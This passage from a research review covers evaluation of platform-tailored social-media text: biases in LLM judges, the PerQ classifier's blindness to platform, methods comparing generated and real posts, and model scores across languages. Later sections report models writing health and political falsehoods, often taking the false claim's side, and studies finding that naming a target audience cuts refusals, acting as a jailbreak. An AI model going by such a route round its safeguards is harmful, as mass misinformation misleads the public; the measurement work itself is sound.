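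This could matter because judges may also favour models from their own family. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested judges on criteria that a program can check, such as an instruction to use no commas. They divided how often a judge wrongly passed its own failed answers by how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no favouritism. On coding tasks, most judges were significantly above 1, and GPT-5 reached about 20. The smallest Qwen model scored 2.21 and the largest 0.83, which is compatible with no bias. The results for model families were similar. The researchers didn't test QwQ-32B, and its score is hard to guess when models in one family differ this much.

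Hiding who wrote a text would not help much. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), where judges ranked medical answers, hiding the names of the models that wrote them removed only about 8% of the bias. Using several judges helps more. In the study by Pombal and colleagues, a committee of five judges from different model families reduced the favouritism without removing it. PerQ's voting rule also limits QwQ's influence, since QwQ can change the result only when the other two judges differ.

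Macko and Pulver publish only the combined results, so readers cannot compare QwQ's grades for the Qwen3 texts with the other judges' grades for the same texts. Comparing QwQ's average grades for Qwen3 with its averages for the other writers would prove little, because such differences can mix bias with real differences in quality, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes in its account of earlier research.

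Voting also can't correct mistakes that all the judges make. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, the majority should have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

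The models tended to go wrong on the same items. Kohli measured this with φ, the average correlation between two judges' errors, and used a standard formula to work out how many independent votes a panel of k judges is worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

With nine judges and the measured φ of 0.391, this gives 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 independent votes. Three judges with the same correlation would be worth about 1.7. That second figure is only an illustration for PerQ, because its judges may be more or less alike than Kohli's and grading posts is a different task. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost always have been right when they agreed. The 43% of PerQ texts with unanimous grades therefore probably include some shared mistakes, such as overrating hashtags in places where people don't use them.

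A panel was still a reasonable choice. Kohli notes that earlier research found panels better than the average single judge, even if they don't beat the best one. Without human ratings, nobody could have known which of PerQ's three judges was best.

### Judges outside English

Researchers know much less about how judge models perform in languages other than English, which make up six of PerQ's seven. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used judge models in multilingual research or for languages with little training data. In 23 of them, the researchers had checked the judge against people or known answers in at least one language, but some had done so only in English, where such a check is needed least. PerQ's only comparison with people also used English articles.

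Judge models often give different verdicts on the same content in different languages. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured agreement across 25 languages and found an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The study included Aya-Expanse, a model trained specifically on many languages, and the results suggested that such training may not directly make a model a better judge.

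In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) tested the same version of Aya-Expanse that graded texts for PerQ. They collected more than a million scores from four judges in 27 languages. The choice of judge explained about seven times as much of the variation in scores as the style of the instructions did. Translating the instructions into the language of the text raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 on a five-point scale but lowered Aya-Expanse's by 0.32. On translations involving African languages, Aya-Expanse's correlation with human scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.40, depending on the instructions.

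These low correlations may not apply to PerQ, because most of its languages have far more training data than Yoruba or Hausa, where Aya-Expanse's scores fell the most. The study covered English, French and German, but not Hungarian, Italian, Russian or Slovak.

*Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (Chung and Freienthal, 2026) provides further evidence on Hungarian, though it is hard to interpret. Six models wrote customer-service conversations in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian from identical specifications, and GPT-5-mini graded them. The models' ranking stayed much the same across languages for grammar, readability and fluency. For coherence, meaning whether the conversation makes sense as a whole, the paper reports almost no relation between the rankings in different languages. This would be worrying for PerQ, because platform fit also depends on the text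 as a whole. But the paper's average coherence scores put the models in nearly the same order in all three languages, with only adjacent models swapping places. This inconsistency makes the coherence results harder to trust than those for grammar and fluency.

If the judges grade some languages more strictly than others, PerQ will have learned to do the same, and part of any gap between languages will come from the grading. Macko acknowledges that the judges may perform better in English, but he thinks the gap in his follow-up is too large for this to explain. Even a consistent judge can be systematically wrong, as *When Languages Disagree* (2026) notes. Mehrabi and colleagues found that the instructions that produced the most consistent scores across languages were not the ones that agreed best with people.

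### The swap test

A grade for platform fit should depend on the platform. One way to check is to grade the same text for different platforms and see whether the grade changes.

PerQ can't pass this test if it works as its developers describe. Macko and Pulver write that when someone uses PerQ, "only the input text is provided", so the program isn't told which platform the text is for. The judges presumably were, since the scale refers to "the platform" throughout, though the paper doesn't state this.

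Suppose PerQ gives the water company's last draft a 3, and an employee who lives in Mill Lane then pastes the same text into a Signal group of 20 neighbours. The hashtag, the thread and the request to repost make no sense there, so a judge who knew about the move should give the text a 0 or a 1. PerQ gives it a 3 again because it receives the same words as before.

"Heads up, no water on Tuesday from 9 to 3. Shall I fill some bottles for your mum?" would suit the Signal group well but would be baffling as a post on X from the water company. PerQ will also give this message the same grade in both places, so the grade will be wrong in at least one.

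The scale's grade g(t, p) depends on both the text t and the platform p, while PerQ calculates f(t) from the text alone. It can infer the platform only from clues in the text, such as its length or a hashtag. For example, the training data might contain four very similar texts with hashtags, three that models wrote for X, where they got a 3, and one for Signal, where it got a 0. PerQ is right most often if it outputs 3 for all four, but it then gets the Signal text wrong. Cases like this may account for some of the three in ten texts that PerQ gets wrong.

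The published tests couldn't have revealed the problem, because every text was graded only for the platform it was written for. Macko and Pulver show that PerQ and the judges give similar results when they compare models, languages and platforms. But PerQ could get the average for Signal right just by recognizing what models usually write when asked for a Signal message, and by having learned that such texts tend to get low grades.

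PerQ is therefore best suited to large batches of texts that were each written for the platform where they appear. If someone copied the same post to five platforms, PerQ would give it the same grade on all five, and that grade could be high. Its grades wouldn't separate copied posts from carefully tailored ones, which is the distinction that matters for a campaign running across several channels.

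Running the swap test on the judges would take little work. Researchers could take 100 texts that scored 3 for X and have the judges grade them again as Signal messages. If the grades hardly fell, the scale or the judges would be rewarding a general social-media style rather than fit to a platform. PerQ's developers could fix the classifier by putting the platform's name in front of each text and retraining it. They would also need to include mismatched examples, such as tweets graded as Signal messages, because otherwise the classifier could still score texts by style alone.

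## Comparing generated posts with real ones and asking readers

A judge model can grade a post against a written scale without comparing it with real posts from the platform. Other methods use real posts or real people. Researchers count features in generated and real posts, train a program to tell the two apart, ask readers for their opinion, or count the likes and clicks a post gets. Comparisons with real posts mostly measure typical fit, while likes and clicks measure promotional fit. Asking readers can measure either, depending on the question.

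Few of these researchers set out to measure platform fit. Some wanted artificial data for research, and others wanted to simulate online debates or sell more advertising, so their results don't always apply directly to platform fit.

### Counting hashtags, emojis and moods

Tari, Šereiva and colleagues (2025), in *Towards High-Fidelity Synthetic Multi-platform Social Media Datasets via Large Language Models*, wanted to create artificial datasets that researchers could share freely, because platforms restrict access to real ones. They started from two collections of real posts. One covered the 2022 US midterm elections on Twitter, Facebook and Reddit, and the other came from Dutch influencers on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash then imitated posts from each platform, and the researchers compared the averages. These are the results for Twitter:

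| | Real tweets | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashtags per tweet | 1.41 | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.52 |
| Mentions of other users per tweet | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Links per tweet | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Emojis per tweet | 0.39 | 1.25 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Negative tweets | 38.3% | 23.3% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| Positive tweets | 26.3% | 49.9% | 44.6% | 35.8% |

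No model came closest to real posts on every measure. GPT-4o included links about as often as real users but used three times as many emojis. Claude matched real users' emoji use almost exactly but left out most of the links. All three models' posts were too positive, especially GPT-4o's. Half of its tweets were positive, compared with only about a quarter of real ones. A program trained on tweets classified the mood of each post, so the mood figures are probably more reliable for Twitter than for long Reddit posts.

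The models reproduced some large differences between platforms. About 73% of the real Reddit posts were negative, compared with 32% of the Facebook posts, and all three models also made their Reddit posts far more negative than their Facebook posts. But they made some odd mistakes. Claude averaged almost one hashtag per Reddit post, whereas real users averaged about one per 25 posts. The influencers' YouTube descriptions contained nearly 11 links on average, often to their accounts elsewhere, while no model averaged more than about three.

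These counts measure typical fit, but only for the kinds of people in the sample, such as influencers. The Facebook posts contained almost no emojis and the Instagram posts about two each, but the Facebook posts were all about an election. Tari and colleagues say it is unclear how much of this difference comes from the platform and how much from the topic.

Averages can also hide how a feature is spread across posts. An average of 1.25 emojis per tweet could mean about one in each tweet or ten in every eighth. The same group had found a related problem with an older model, GPT-3.5. In *Leveraging GPT for the Generation of Multi-Platform Social Media Datasets for Research*, Tari, Khan and colleagues (2024) found its posts convincing one at a time but not as a collection, because the model rarely reused hashtags or mentioned the same user twice. In 1,000 real YouTube descriptions, influencers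 mentioned 82 different users a total of about 1,000 times. One set of 1,000 generated descriptions had about 50 mentions, practically all of different users. On Instagram, each real hashtag appeared about 1.8 times on average and each generated one about 1.25 times. But on Twitter their figures work out at about 1.25 for both, so the problem isn't equally serious on every platform.

A judge who grades one post at a time can't notice any of this, but someone scrolling through an account might notice, for example, that a bakery invents a new hashtag every morning and never reuses it.

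Tari and colleagues also grouped the posts by topic. When the models imitated a mixture of election posts from all three platforms, the war in Ukraine and abortion were among the five largest topics in the real posts but not in any model's posts. GPT-4o wrote more about Medicare and Elon Musk. These differences matter to anyone who wants a realistic dataset, but they are weak evidence about platform fit, since a tweet about Medicare can suit Twitter as well as one about Ukraine.

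### Similarity in meaning

Researchers often compare texts through embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To compare two lists, a and b, researchers usually treat them as arrows and calculate the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom multiplies the lengths of the arrows. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If "The library now opens on Sundays" becomes (3, 4) and "Sunday opening at the library, finally" becomes (4, 3), each arrow has a length of 5 and the similarity is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. If "Has anyone lost an umbrella?" becomes (4, −3), its similarity to the first text is (12 − 12) / 25 = 0.

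When Tari and colleagues compared every generated tweet with every real one, the average similarity was 0.23 or 0.24 for each of the three models. For YouTube descriptions, it was between 0.37 and 0.39. These numbers are hard to judge because the researchers don't report the average similarity between real posts. Two real tweets about the same election may score no higher than 0.23.

Very high similarity can be a sign of copying. Gemini's YouTube descriptions produced 292 matches with real ones at a similarity above 0.8, and its tweets produced 21. Some of these may be near-copies, since in the group's earlier work GPT-3.5 sometimes just reproduced the examples it was given.

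The result also depends on how researchers combine the comparisons. One score in *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* is the average similarity between each generated tweet and the real tweet closest to it. Another does the reverse, matching each real tweet to the closest generated one. Suppose a library has tweeted about Sunday hours, a lost umbrella and a burst pipe, and a model writes three tweets, all about Sunday hours. If each has a similarity of 0.9 to the real tweet about Sundays and 0.1 to the others, the first score is 0.9. The second is only (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.37, because no generated tweet resembles the ones about the umbrella or the pipe. A researcher who reported only the first score would miss how repetitive the model was.

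Embedding similarity is a weak measure of platform fit. The water company's formal letter and its joke about shampoo contain much the same news, so an embedding model would probably rate them as similar, even though only the joke suits X. The method is more useful for checking whether a rewritten post keeps the original message.

### Training a classifier to tell them apart

Researchers can let a program find the differences between generated and real posts instead of choosing which features to count. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) did this in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, using replies from X, Bluesky (a public network similar to X) and r/politics, a political forum on Reddit. The name refers to Alan Turing's proposal to test a machine by whether people can tell its conversation from a human's, though here a program does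 the judging.

Nine open-weight models wrote one-sentence replies to real messages, each in the style of a particular user. The researchers had 20 real replies from each of 250 users on X and 492 on Reddit. For Bluesky they had 59 clusters of similar accounts instead of individual users. They mixed the generated replies with an equal number written by people, trained a classifier on part of the mixture and tested it on the rest. A classifier that can't distinguish the two is right 50% of the time, so accuracy near 50% means the imitation is good.

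The classifier was right at least 85% of the time when the models worked from a description of each user, which is the usual method in this field. After the researchers optimized the models' output in several ways, the classifier was still right 70% to 80% of the time. A model with 70 billion parameters did no better than much smaller ones.

The models imitated X best and Reddit worst. Pagan and colleagues suggest that the models may have been trained on more text from X, or that conversation on Reddit is more varied. The task may also have contributed, because one sentence is a normal length for a reply on X but can be short for Reddit. Word count was one of the features that helped identify the generated replies on Reddit.

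This test measures typical fit, but it also picks up signs of machine writing that have nothing to do with the platform. On X, hashtag and emoji use was at first one of the clearest differences between the models and real users. After optimization it mattered much less, while word length and emotional tone mattered more. The models had become better at following X's customs, but the classifier still recognized most of their replies from other features. An accuracy of 75% therefore doesn't measure how badly the replies fit X. It also doesn't show how well an ordinary text detector would do, because this classifier was trained on replies from the same models to the same kinds of message.

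A more direct test would train a classifier only on real posts to predict which platform a text comes from, then apply it to generated posts. If it assigned most generated tweets to X, the language model would have captured something specific to X. The test would underrate plain posts that fit everywhere, but signs of machine writing that are the same on every platform would not affect it.

Pagan and colleagues also found a tension between sounding human and keeping the meaning. They had the models write many versions of each reply, and compared the version closest in meaning to the user's real reply with the version that seemed most human. The figures are median embedding similarities to the real reply:

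| | Bluesky | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Version closest in meaning | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Version that seemed most human | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

The version closest in meaning was rarely the one that seemed most human, and the two matched barely more often than by chance. The researchers conclude that closeness in meaning and seeming human are competing aims in current models.

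That may be too strong. Pagan and colleagues chose the version closest in meaning by comparing each one with the real reply, so an improvement in the second row was almost guaranteed. A low similarity also doesn't make a reply wrong. If someone posts that rain has ruined the village fair, "we got soaked too" and "should have booked the hall" are both sensible answers with different meanings. The conflict might be smaller when the message is fixed, as when a library wants its opening hours rewritten for X and anyone can check whether the hours are still right, but the study tested only replies.

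### Asking readers which text is real

People notice different things than a classifier does. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed participants a real Reddit post followed by two conversations side by side, one written by Reddit users and the other by a model. The conversations had the same length and structure, and participants had to say which was human. After excluding people who failed attention checks, the researchers had 1,205 answers from 203 participants.

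Participants correctly distinguished the generated conversation from the human one 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. They were right more often when GPT-4o had generated the conversation (66%) than when Llama 3 70B had (56%). Longer conversations weren't reliably easier to judge.

The researchers then asked participants how they had recognised the generated comments, and analysed the answers of the 58 most successful. About 83% mentioned style, nearly half mentioned tone, such as a lack of sarcasm or humour, and about a fifth found the generated comments too formal or polished. Some said the generated comments were longer, although the researchers had told the models to match the human word counts. Bouleimen and colleagues suspect that these comments felt wordier because the models said less in the same number of words, in which case the participants noticed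 a real difference but wrongly attributed it to length.

Participants judged who wrote the text, not whether it belonged on Reddit. But several of the clues relate to Reddit's norms of conduct. A courteous, complete and humourless answer stands out there, and would probably attract less attention on LinkedIn. The experiment is therefore a reasonable test of typical fit, although participants may also have recognized habits they associate with chatbots on any platform.

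Readers aren't always reliable, even about their own writing. In a small experiment in *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics*, 19 people rated how likely they would be to write each of 20 tweets generated from their own past ones. The researchers included two of each person's real tweets as a check and excluded seven of the 19 people for failing it. Some may have forgotten what they had posted. Such ratings also measure persona consistency rather than platform fit.

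### Asking readers which text they prefer

Aldous and colleagues compared GPT-4's posts with AJ+'s and asked participants which they preferred, a measure closer to promotional fit. Each participant judged three pairs of posts for a platform they used. The posts in a pair differed only in their text, and the researchers hid the numbers of likes and comments. Participants also rated both posts on ten scales, including clarity, the strength of the call to action and how likely they would be to share the post.

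| | Facebook | Instagram | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred GPT-4's post | 541 of 903 (60%) | No significant difference | 481 of 858 (56%) |
| Scales on which GPT-4 scored significantly higher | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Largest effect size (r) | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

The effect size r measures how large a difference is. By a common convention, 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium, so even the largest effects here were modest. A few of the differences may be due to chance, since 30 tests at the usual 5% threshold would be expected to produce one or two significant results even if no real differences existed. GPT-4's advantages in comments on X and calls to action on Instagram only narrowly met that threshold.

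The largest effect, 0.22, was for tone on Facebook, where GPT-4's posts sounded more formal than AJ+'s. This doesn't show that the formality suited Facebook, since it would be a fault in some posts, such as a neighbour's post about a missing cat.

Participants rated how likely they would be to read, like, comment on or share each post. On Facebook they rated GPT-4's posts higher for all four actions, but on X only for commenting. These results are also less solid than they sound, because participants only predicted what they would do, and they had read the posts carefully, which people scrolling past dozens of posts usually don't do. GPT-4's posts also tended to be longer, which the researchers acknowledge may have influenced the ratings.

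The AJ+ posts date from May to July 2023, and the researchers used GPT-4 in August 2023. Newer models may do better or worse on each platform, so the preferences in the table reflect what one early model could do.

The study can't show whether readers liked the tailoring or just GPT-4's writing, because it had no untailored GPT-4 posts for comparison. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), which tested generic and personalized donation appeals, suggests that this matters. Appeals written by language models scored 0.20 standard deviations higher for engagement than those written by people. But the models' generic and personalized appeals did equally well, so personalization can't explain their lead. Appeals that the researchers call "falsely personalized" did worse than either. The paper tested personalization for readers rather than platforms, but an experiment on platform fit could use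 the same kind of comparison by showing X users a post that a model had written for Facebook.

To find out why people preferred one post or the other, Aldous and colleagues used software to build six fictional personas from the survey data and asked them for their reasons. One answer was that human posts felt more "authentic". A language model wrote these answers, so they are guesses about the participants' reasons and not evidence of them.

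### Measuring likes, clicks and replies

Measuring real engagement avoids relying on what readers say they would do, but factors other than the text also affect engagement. The 30 AJ+ videos got a median of 3,466 likes on Instagram, 156 on Facebook and 73 on X. AJ+ had 11 million followers on Facebook and fewer than a million on Instagram, so follower numbers can't explain why the videos got more likes on Instagram than on Facebook. Nor is the difference good evidence that the captions were responsible. To learn how the text affects engagement, researchers have to keep everything else as equal as possible.

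*The effect of wording on message propagation* (Tan, Lee and Pang, 2014) compared pairs of tweets in which the same person shared the same link in different words, to see which version got more retweets. The researchers kept only pairs posted within 12 hours of each other by accounts with more than 5,000 followers, because under those conditions two identical tweets got about the same number of retweets. Further filtering left 11,404 pairs. Longer and more informative tweets spread further, and so did tweets that asked people to retweet them.

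Tan and colleagues then asked 106 people to guess the winner in a sample of the pairs. They were right 61.3% of the time on average, while a majority vote of 39 answers per pair was right 73% of the time. Readers can therefore predict to some extent what will spread, but a single reader's opinion is a poor substitute for the real count.

When Tan and colleagues collected their data, Twitter showed tweets in strict chronological order. X now also ranks posts, so a wording that gets more reposts there may have appealed more to readers or may just have been shown to more of them.

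Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, applied the same idea to company accounts. They built 1.57 million pairs of similar tweets with different numbers of likes, and tested whether models could predict or write the more popular version. The tweets in a pair could be up to 45 days apart, which leaves more room for outside events to affect likes, although they found no significant link between the time gap and the difference in likes. They call the result a measure of persuasiveness, but it is closer to a measure of promotional fit, because people can like a company's tweet without buying its product.

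A randomized experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, tested two models that suggest new versions of an advertiser's text. One had learned to imitate a selection of good advertisements, and the other was also trained on which texts had attracted more clicks. For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American Facebook advertisers to one model or the other. Advertisers with the click-trained model got 6.7% more clicks per view, which shows that a platform's own data can improve promotional fit. However, the experiment did not compare either model with human writers, and advertisers could edit or ignore the suggestions.

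The newest field data on ordinary posts come from LinkedIn. Wu and colleagues used a text detector to score 995,629 posts from June 2025 to February 2026 between 0 and 1 for signs of AI writing. Posts that scored 0.1 higher than the same author's other posts got 1.5% more reactions and comments. Among the visible features of the posts, greater length accounted for about 60% of this difference and fewer links for 34%. The scale introduced with PerQ rewards requests for a response, but these accounted for only about 5%. Once the researchers held all the features constant, AI writing had no significant association with total engagement.

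The researchers also followed authors over time. Those whose AI scores rose by at least 0.1 got 5.6% more engagement per post in the second half of the period, and those whose scores fell by at least that much got 6.4% less. These authors weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so other changes may explain the difference. Someone who starts to take LinkedIn seriously might write longer posts and begin using AI at the same time. The AI score is also rough, since posts from before ChatGPT's release averaged 0.39, not far below the 0.50 average for recent posts.

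*Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024), an older study, points the other way. It found that articles on Medium, a blogging platform, got fewer likes and comments if a detector classified them as AI-generated. The gap was fairly small, but it held for authors with few followers and for authors with many. Wu and colleagues compared each author's posts with one another, which is a better control than grouping different authors by their number of followers. But the platforms, dates and kinds of text also differ, so both findings could be right.

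*@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik et al., 2026) compares replies on X from Grok, a chatbot that users can summon into a public conversation, with human replies in the same threads. Grok's replies received 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies. This gap is weak evidence about whether Grok's wording suits X, because everyone could see that Grok had written the replies, and people usually summon it to answer a question or settle an argument, which may leave less to discuss. The gap does show that readers respond to who wrote a reply as well as to its text, and covert accounts hide who is writing.

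Engagement is a poor measure of how typical a post is. Many ordinary posts get few likes, and a post can become popular because it is unlike the others. For example, a library's post on X announcing its Sunday hours in medieval English might get more likes than any of its usual posts.

None of these studies covers Telegram or Signal. Researchers could apply most of the methods to public Telegram channels, where they can collect real posts and view counts. On Signal, they would need chat members to share their messages or take part in an experiment.

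### What each method needs, captures and misses

| Method | Kind of fit | Needs | Captures | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting features | Typical | Real posts from comparable accounts | Too many or too few hashtags, links or emojis, and the wrong mood | Whether a particular post reads naturally |
| Embedding similarity | Mostly subject matter, not fit | Real posts and an embedding model | Whether the message or topics match | Format and much of the tone |
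| Classifier test | Typical, mixed with signs of machine writing | Many real and generated posts for training | Differences that nobody thought to count | Whether a difference has anything to do with the platform |
| Asking which text is real | Mostly typical | Real posts and readers who know the platform | Humour, formality and manners | Patterns too subtle for readers to notice |
| Asking which text readers prefer | Promotional | Pairs of posts with the same content | Clarity and appeal | What people do when nobody asks them |
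| Likes, clicks and replies | Promotional | Platform data and a fair comparison | Real behaviour | Whether a post looks ordinary, and anything in private chats |

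## How well models tailor text, and when they refuse

The texts that Macko and Pulver collected to train PerQ also show which models tailor best, and in which languages. The researchers made these comparisons using only their 4,000 test texts. Each grade makes up a quarter of those texts, so the percentages differ somewhat from those in the full collection of 25,200.

### Large models, new texts and English

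In all three model families, the larger model wrote better-fitting texts than the smaller one. The gap was almost negligible for Gemma-3 and widest for Llama, whose 3-billion-parameter version adapted its texts poorly.

The models also did better when they wrote a new text from a headline than when they rewrote the body of an article. Twice as many of the new texts got a 3, the top grade. If that ratio holds in the full collection, about 22% of the new texts and 11% of the rewritten ones got a 3.

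Given only a headline such as "Lake reopens after algae scare", a model can write something short and lively, but it has to guess or omit the date of the reopening. The scale does not score accuracy. A press officer usually has the full notice and wants it rewritten, and the models were worse at that task.

English texts fitted best. Slovak had the largest share of 0s and Hungarian the smallest share of 3s. Macko and Pulver attribute the English lead to the models' training data, which is mostly in English, though uneven grading may explain part of it.

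### Why the Signal texts scored so low

Only 6% of the Signal texts in the test set got a 3, far below the share for the other platforms. A quarter of all the test texts got a 3, so the share for X and Telegram must have been around a third. The full collection has a smaller share of 3s than the test set, so the figure for all 8,400 Signal texts was probably nearer 4%.

The Signal texts did much worse than the Telegram texts, more likely because of the scale's criteria than because it lacks Signal examples. The criteria make some sense for a Telegram channel, which is a place for broadcasting, but not for a chat among 20 neighbours. The lack of examples can't be the main problem, because the scale has no Telegram examples either.

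The scale is therefore probably the main reason so few texts scored 3, but the models may also have written texts that didn't suit the platform. If they responded to a request for a Signal message with an announcement full of hashtags, a sensible person would have marked it down too. A few regular Signal users could settle the question by reading a hundred of the texts.

### Sixteen models in ten languages

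Macko's study of January 2026 covers more models and more languages. He took six false claims about health or politics from the earlier study by Zugecova and colleagues, such as the claim that cannabis is a "cancer killer". He asked 16 models to write about each claim for three audiences (European conservatives, city dwellers and nobody in particular) and three platforms (X, Telegram and Mastodon, which replaced Signal). The models had to argue both for and against each claim in ten languages. That makes 6 × 3 × 3 × 10 × 2 = 1,080 requests per model, and the models produced 17,280 texts in total.

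Seven of the languages are Central European: Croatian, Czech, German, Hungarian, Polish, Slovak and Slovenian. Macko added English, Estonian and Ukrainian. All the models are open-weight and have between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters.

Of the texts for a named audience, 47% scored above 0 for platform fit and 37% for group fit. The comparison is rough because the two scales differ, but a 0 means no tailoring on either scale. In more than half of the cases, the judges saw no adaptation to the platform or the model refused to write the text.

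The averages hide enormous differences between models. In this table, the scores combine platform fit and group fit and run from 0 to 3:

| Model | English | German | Estonian | All ten languages | Words per text | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 2.58 | 2.43 | 1.74 | 2.21 | 340 | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 2.50 | 2.26 | 1.91 | 2.10 | 238 | 3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.06 | 1.68 | 0.97 | 1.38 | 171 | 0% |
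| Gemma-2-9B | 1.40 | 1.25 | 0.83 | 1.20 | 181 | 6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.65 | 1.40 | 0.88 | 1.04 | 115 | 1% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 2.31 | 1.67 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 118 | 2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.01 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 183 | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 111 | 32% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 428 | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 439 | 26% |
| Average of all 16 | 1.52 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 244 | 10% |

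The two Gemma-3 models scored highest in every language. Larger models usually beat smaller ones from the same family, but Gemma-3-4B scored slightly higher than Gemma-3-27B. Gemma-2-27B did worse than much smaller Gemma-2 models because its texts in languages other than English were full of redundant material and failed translations. In English, Qwen3-1.7B scored higher than Llama-3.3-70B, which has about 40 times as many parameters.

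Every model did best in English. Mistral-Nemo nearly matched the Gemma-3 models there, but it fell behind in German and mostly failed in the other eight languages. Part of the gap between languages has little to do with tailoring, because the judges found noise in about 2% of the English texts but roughly 30% of the texts in those eight languages. About a quarter of the Slovak texts weren't properly in Slovak. But the main differences between languages remained when Macko left out the noisy texts and the refusals.

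The word counts are a reason to distrust the highest scores. Gemma-3-4B averaged 340 words per text. An ordinary post on X fits about 50 words, so if the model kept to that limit on X, its texts for Telegram and Mastodon must have averaged nearly 500. Some of the extra words may be disclaimers, which the model added to 29% of its texts. Even so, many of the texts were probably too long for the platform. The scale is supposed to reward concise texts, but the judges seem to have given high scores to long ones if the style was right.

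All 16 models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025 and are much weaker than the best models of December 2026. One of these newer models, Claude Fable 5.2, is the public version of a model that formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours during testing, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Macko's scores are therefore best read as a minimum for what newer models can do. But a small, free model already averaged 2.58 out of 3 in English, so better models can improve little on this scale except in other languages.

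### Texts that took the wrong side

In half of the requests, Macko asked the models to argue against the false claim. When judge models classified the resulting texts by stance, about as many supported the claim as opposed it. The Gemma-3, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models and Llama-3.3-70B all tended to produce text supporting the claim even when told to oppose it. Excluding refusals and noise made little difference.

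Macko suspects that the requests partly caused the pattern, because each described the claim in favourable terms. The judges may also have made mistakes, for example if a text spent three sentences on the claim before rejecting it. But the pattern is too strong to dismiss, and the fit scores don't reveal it, because a post can score 3 for fit while arguing the opposite of what its author wanted.

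### How often the open-weight models refused

On average, the models refused about 10% of requests. Llama-3.1-70B refused most often, at 32%, and the three smallest Llama models refused between 22% and 26%. Llama-3.3-70B, a later model of the same size as Llama-3.1-70B, refused only 1% and had twice its fit score. Some of that gain may come from refusing less, since a refusal can't fit a platform.

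Some models wrote the text but added a disclaimer. Gemma-3-27B refused 3% of requests and put a disclaimer in 44% of its texts. A disclaimer is a much weaker safeguard than a refusal because the user still gets the post.

| Language | Refusals | Disclaimers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 19% | 28% |
| Ukrainian | 13% | 15% |
| German | 11% | 21% |
| Estonian, Croatian, Slovak | 9% | 13–16% |
| Czech, Slovenian | 8% | 14–15% |
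| Polish | 7% | 15% |
| Hungarian | 5% | 15% |

The models therefore refused most often in English, the language they wrote best. Someone who wanted misleading posts in Hungarian would have been refused less often but received worse posts. The low refusal rates outside English may overstate the models' willingness to help, since some of the texts that weren't refusals were gibberish.

### Whether asking for a tailored text lowers refusals

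Two studies found that models were more willing to write a false article if the request also named an audience. Both tested older models and looked at personalization for groups.

In the first, which produced the PerDisNews dataset, Zugecova and colleagues asked models for each article with no audience specified, with an audience named, and with an audience described in detail. They report refusals in 5.2%, 4.5% and 3.5% of cases, respectively. These figures seem to be shares of all 2,268 articles, because Gemma-2-27B alone refused about two-thirds of its requests, or 11% of the total. Each kind of request accounts for a third of the articles, so the refusal rates for the three kinds would be about 16%, 14% and 11%.

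Requests that described a detailed audience drew roughly a third fewer refusals. Zugecova and colleagues write that personalization worked as a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They also say it may not be the cause, since the personalized requests differed in other ways, such as length. They saw the same pattern in each model, but more than 80% of the refusals came from Gemma. GPT-4o, Mistral-Nemo and Vicuna refused 1% of requests or fewer, so their refusal rates had little room to fall.

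Leite, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *A Multilingual, Large-Scale Study*, repeated the comparison with far more material. Their AI-TRAITS dataset contains about 1.6 million texts that eight models wrote from 324 false stories in English, Russian, Portuguese and Hindi. The 150 imaginary readers combine a country, a generation and a political orientation. The researchers counted how often a model wrote a fluent article without refusing or adding a warning:

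| | No audience named | Audience named |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 78.2% | 82.2% |
| Grok-2 | 98.0% | 98.8% |
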